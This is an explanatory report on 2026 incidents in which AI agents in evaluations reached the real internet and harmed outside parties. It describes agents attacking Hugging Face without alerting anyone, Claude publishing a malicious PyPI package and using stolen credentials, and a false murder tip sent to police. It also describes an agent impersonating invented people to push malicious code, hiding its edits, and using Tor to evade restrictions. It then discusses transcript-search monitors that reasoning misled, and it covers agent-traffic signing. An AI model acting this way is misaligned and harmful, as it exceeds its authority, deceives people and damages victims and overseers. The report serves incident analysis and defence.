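Poor containment explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. Some wrote that they didn't have permission to attack Hugging Face, and a few refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one.

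Calling the agents "rogue" is accurate if it means they knowingly went beyond their instructions, but misleading if it suggests they had turned against people. They were trying to pass a test OpenAI had given them, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from humans.

Word choice also affects who gets blamed, as it did with JADEPUFFER. Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris worm. A student released that program as an experiment in 1988, and it spread across the early internet. One of Schneier's readers replied that prosecutors proved intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

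The comparison is weakest on intent, because the student chose to release a program onto other people's computers, while nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen to send agents to Hugging Face. In its lawsuit, California avoids this problem by arguing that the attack was foreseeable. What OpenAI's staff saw in May and June may matter more to that argument than anything the agents wrote in July.

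## Unintended AI actions on outside websites and services

After OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar break-ins and found several. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but most of the people and organisations affected by these smaller incidents noticed nothing or mistook what they saw for a common nuisance such as spam. They had little reason to suspect an AI, and usually learned that one was involved only if its developer found the incident and told them.

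### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers hacking exercises in which Claude had to find a secret string in a fictional company's network. The prompts described the network as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

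In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's programmers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package didn't exist, so if Claude published a malicious one under the same name, the company's computers would install it. Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then used a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

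The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages automatically to check them for malware. Claude's hidden code sent back the company's login details, and Claude used them to get into a database.

PyPI's security systems correctly treated the package as malware and removed it automatically. Criminals also upload malicious packages from throwaway accounts, so PyPI had no particular reason to suspect an AI.

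In the other two incidents, Claude broke into companies through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. One company's web address matched the name of a fictional company. An unreleased model found the other company after scanning about 9,000 targets, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic says the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Elsewhere in the same report, it says none of the three had detected anything, although it was still trying to contact the third.

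Nobody meant Claude to attack a real company, but it is less clear how far Claude misunderstood what it was doing. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, partly on the grounds that the computers' clocks showed 2026.

In September, Anthropic revised this account. Its researchers had edited what Mythos 5 saw in the PyPI exercise to make it clearer that the internet was real, then re-run the model from various points. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It also says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

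### The false murder tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

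According to the tip, its writer recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website gave no description. The tip included a request for the police to get in touch, but the name and contact fields were empty. A careful reader might have doubted the tip for these reasons without suspecting an AI, since people also send vague anonymous tips and simple spam programs also fill in forms.

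The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam label probably saved detectives some work, but it also meant nobody had a reason to ask where the tip came from.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic says it told the police on 8 October, but the police say it was 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was closer to twelve weeks, and nearly nine-tenths of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better detection would have helped the police much more than faster notification.

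Anthropic says it told the department as soon as it finished its technical review. It thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The police objected that an AI had presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a murder. Both can be right, because a false tip can waste detectives' time whatever its purpose.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip and also covers cases that would have been even harder to notice. In one case that Bot Mutiny describes, Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. The server presumably received valid tokens, much as it would from the map itself. Anthropic has not named the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders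 can't ask them what they saw.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that July while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

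AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Out-Law notes that the agents had not been told what they were forbidden to do online. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led agents to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. These mistakes can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the information they needed.

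Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

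In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

A maintainer in this position sees what appear to be several people supporting a suspicious piece of code. They might well suspect a human attacker, because fake contributors helped get a back door into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in an attack discovered in 2024. The maintainer could reject the code without knowing who or what had written it.

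AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general security alarm flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Dedicated monitoring of the exercise might have caught the agents sooner, but AISI had none in place.

### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic had to find its incidents afterwards, by searching the transcripts of its models' work. How long this took varied greatly:

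| Incident | Recipient's response at the time | Happened | Found | Recipient told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Three break-ins, one through PyPI | PyPI removed the package; at least two organisations noticed nothing | April or later | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False tip to police | Marked as spam | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October |
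| AISI's tests | A maintainer rejected the code | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its account |

The first search covered 141,006 runs and used AI agents to find those in which Claude had reached the internet. Within a day it had found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August, while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and found the January break-in among them.

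Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A better test would be to hide invented incidents of many kinds among the real transcripts and count how many the search finds.

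A large search will also miss some cases. Even with a low rate of false alarms among 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to read thousands of wrongly flagged ones. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more of the minor or ambiguous cases.

The police tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic reported this search. The transcript may not have been among the 481 million, or the search may have missed it or judged it less severe. Checking for internet access would not have singled it out, because the model's task was to use real web pages. Finding it would have required looking for submitted forms and judging whether each was harmless.

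The model's written reasoning can also mislead people or software reading the transcript. Anthropic found that monitors that read this reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because Claude's claims about a simulation misled them too. Searching for Claude's actions, such as uploading a package to PyPI, would be less prone to this error.

Developers can search only the transcripts they have. AISI ran Anthropic's model on AISI's systems, so Anthropic could not rely on its records to find those incidents. Blocking an action before it happens avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops a task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

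### Labelling agents so that recipients can recognise them

*Say Shibboleth* uses decoys to identify a model from its behaviour, but that would hardly have worked on a three-sentence tip. Identifying the model would be easier if developers labelled their agents' traffic.

The simplest label is the user agent, a short text that any web request can include to name the software sending it. Programs that collect web pages for AI companies commonly use names such as GPTBot or ClaudeBot. But an agent that works through an ordinary browser may send the browser's usual user agent, and anybody can copy a trusted program's name.

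Some companies, including Google and OpenAI, publish the internet addresses that their web crawlers use, so a website can check whether a visitor's address is on the list. An impostor can't easily use one of those addresses, because the website's replies would go to the real owner. The method works less well for agents that run on customers' computers or share a cloud provider's addresses with other software.

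A site can verify signed requests whatever address they come from. The developer creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. That site checks the signature against the published key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and it can't be reused on another site or after it expires.

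In 2025, OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent using HTTP Message Signatures, a standard from 2024. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can verify these signatures. An extension of the standard, Web Bot Auth, is meant to give all automated visitors a common way to sign their requests. A signature identifies the company behind the agent but not the person who gave the agent its task.

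A signature on the false tip could have let the police website immediately identify the sender as an Anthropic agent and either reject the form or alert somebody. But the website would have had to check signatures, which a small site might never do unless its hosting company did it automatically.

Labels would probably have failed in the PyPI case, because nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had a reason to set up signing on machines they thought were offline. AISI knew its agents were online, but one used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, which would have hidden its IP address. An agent may therefore avoid identification while pursuing its task, even when its developer wants it to be identifiable. A developer could reduce this risk by forcing all traffic through a gateway that adds the signature and blocks anything it can't sign. The gateway would have to decrypt the agent's web traffic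 to add the signature.

Hostile operators can leave their requests unsigned. A missing signature wouldn't identify them as hostile, because most requests from people are unsigned too. Signatures could still let defenders set aside known, harmless agents and spend more time on the rest. They would also help if a criminal misused a company's hosted agent, since the victim would know which company had the logs. An attacker who runs a harness on their own computer would not leave that lead.

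A website or service that suspects a problem with an automated visitor would benefit from having someone to report it to. The HTTP standard recommends that automated visitors include their operator's email address, but a hostile operator can omit it or give a false one. Internet registries also list abuse contacts for IP addresses, though for a rented server these usually lead to the hosting company.

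Developers also need contacts at outside organisations, because they may have to warn ones that haven't noticed a problem. A website can publish a contact in a file called security.txt, which has had a formal standard since 2022. Such a file might have helped Anthropic, which was still trying to reach one of the three organisations three days after it began notifying them.
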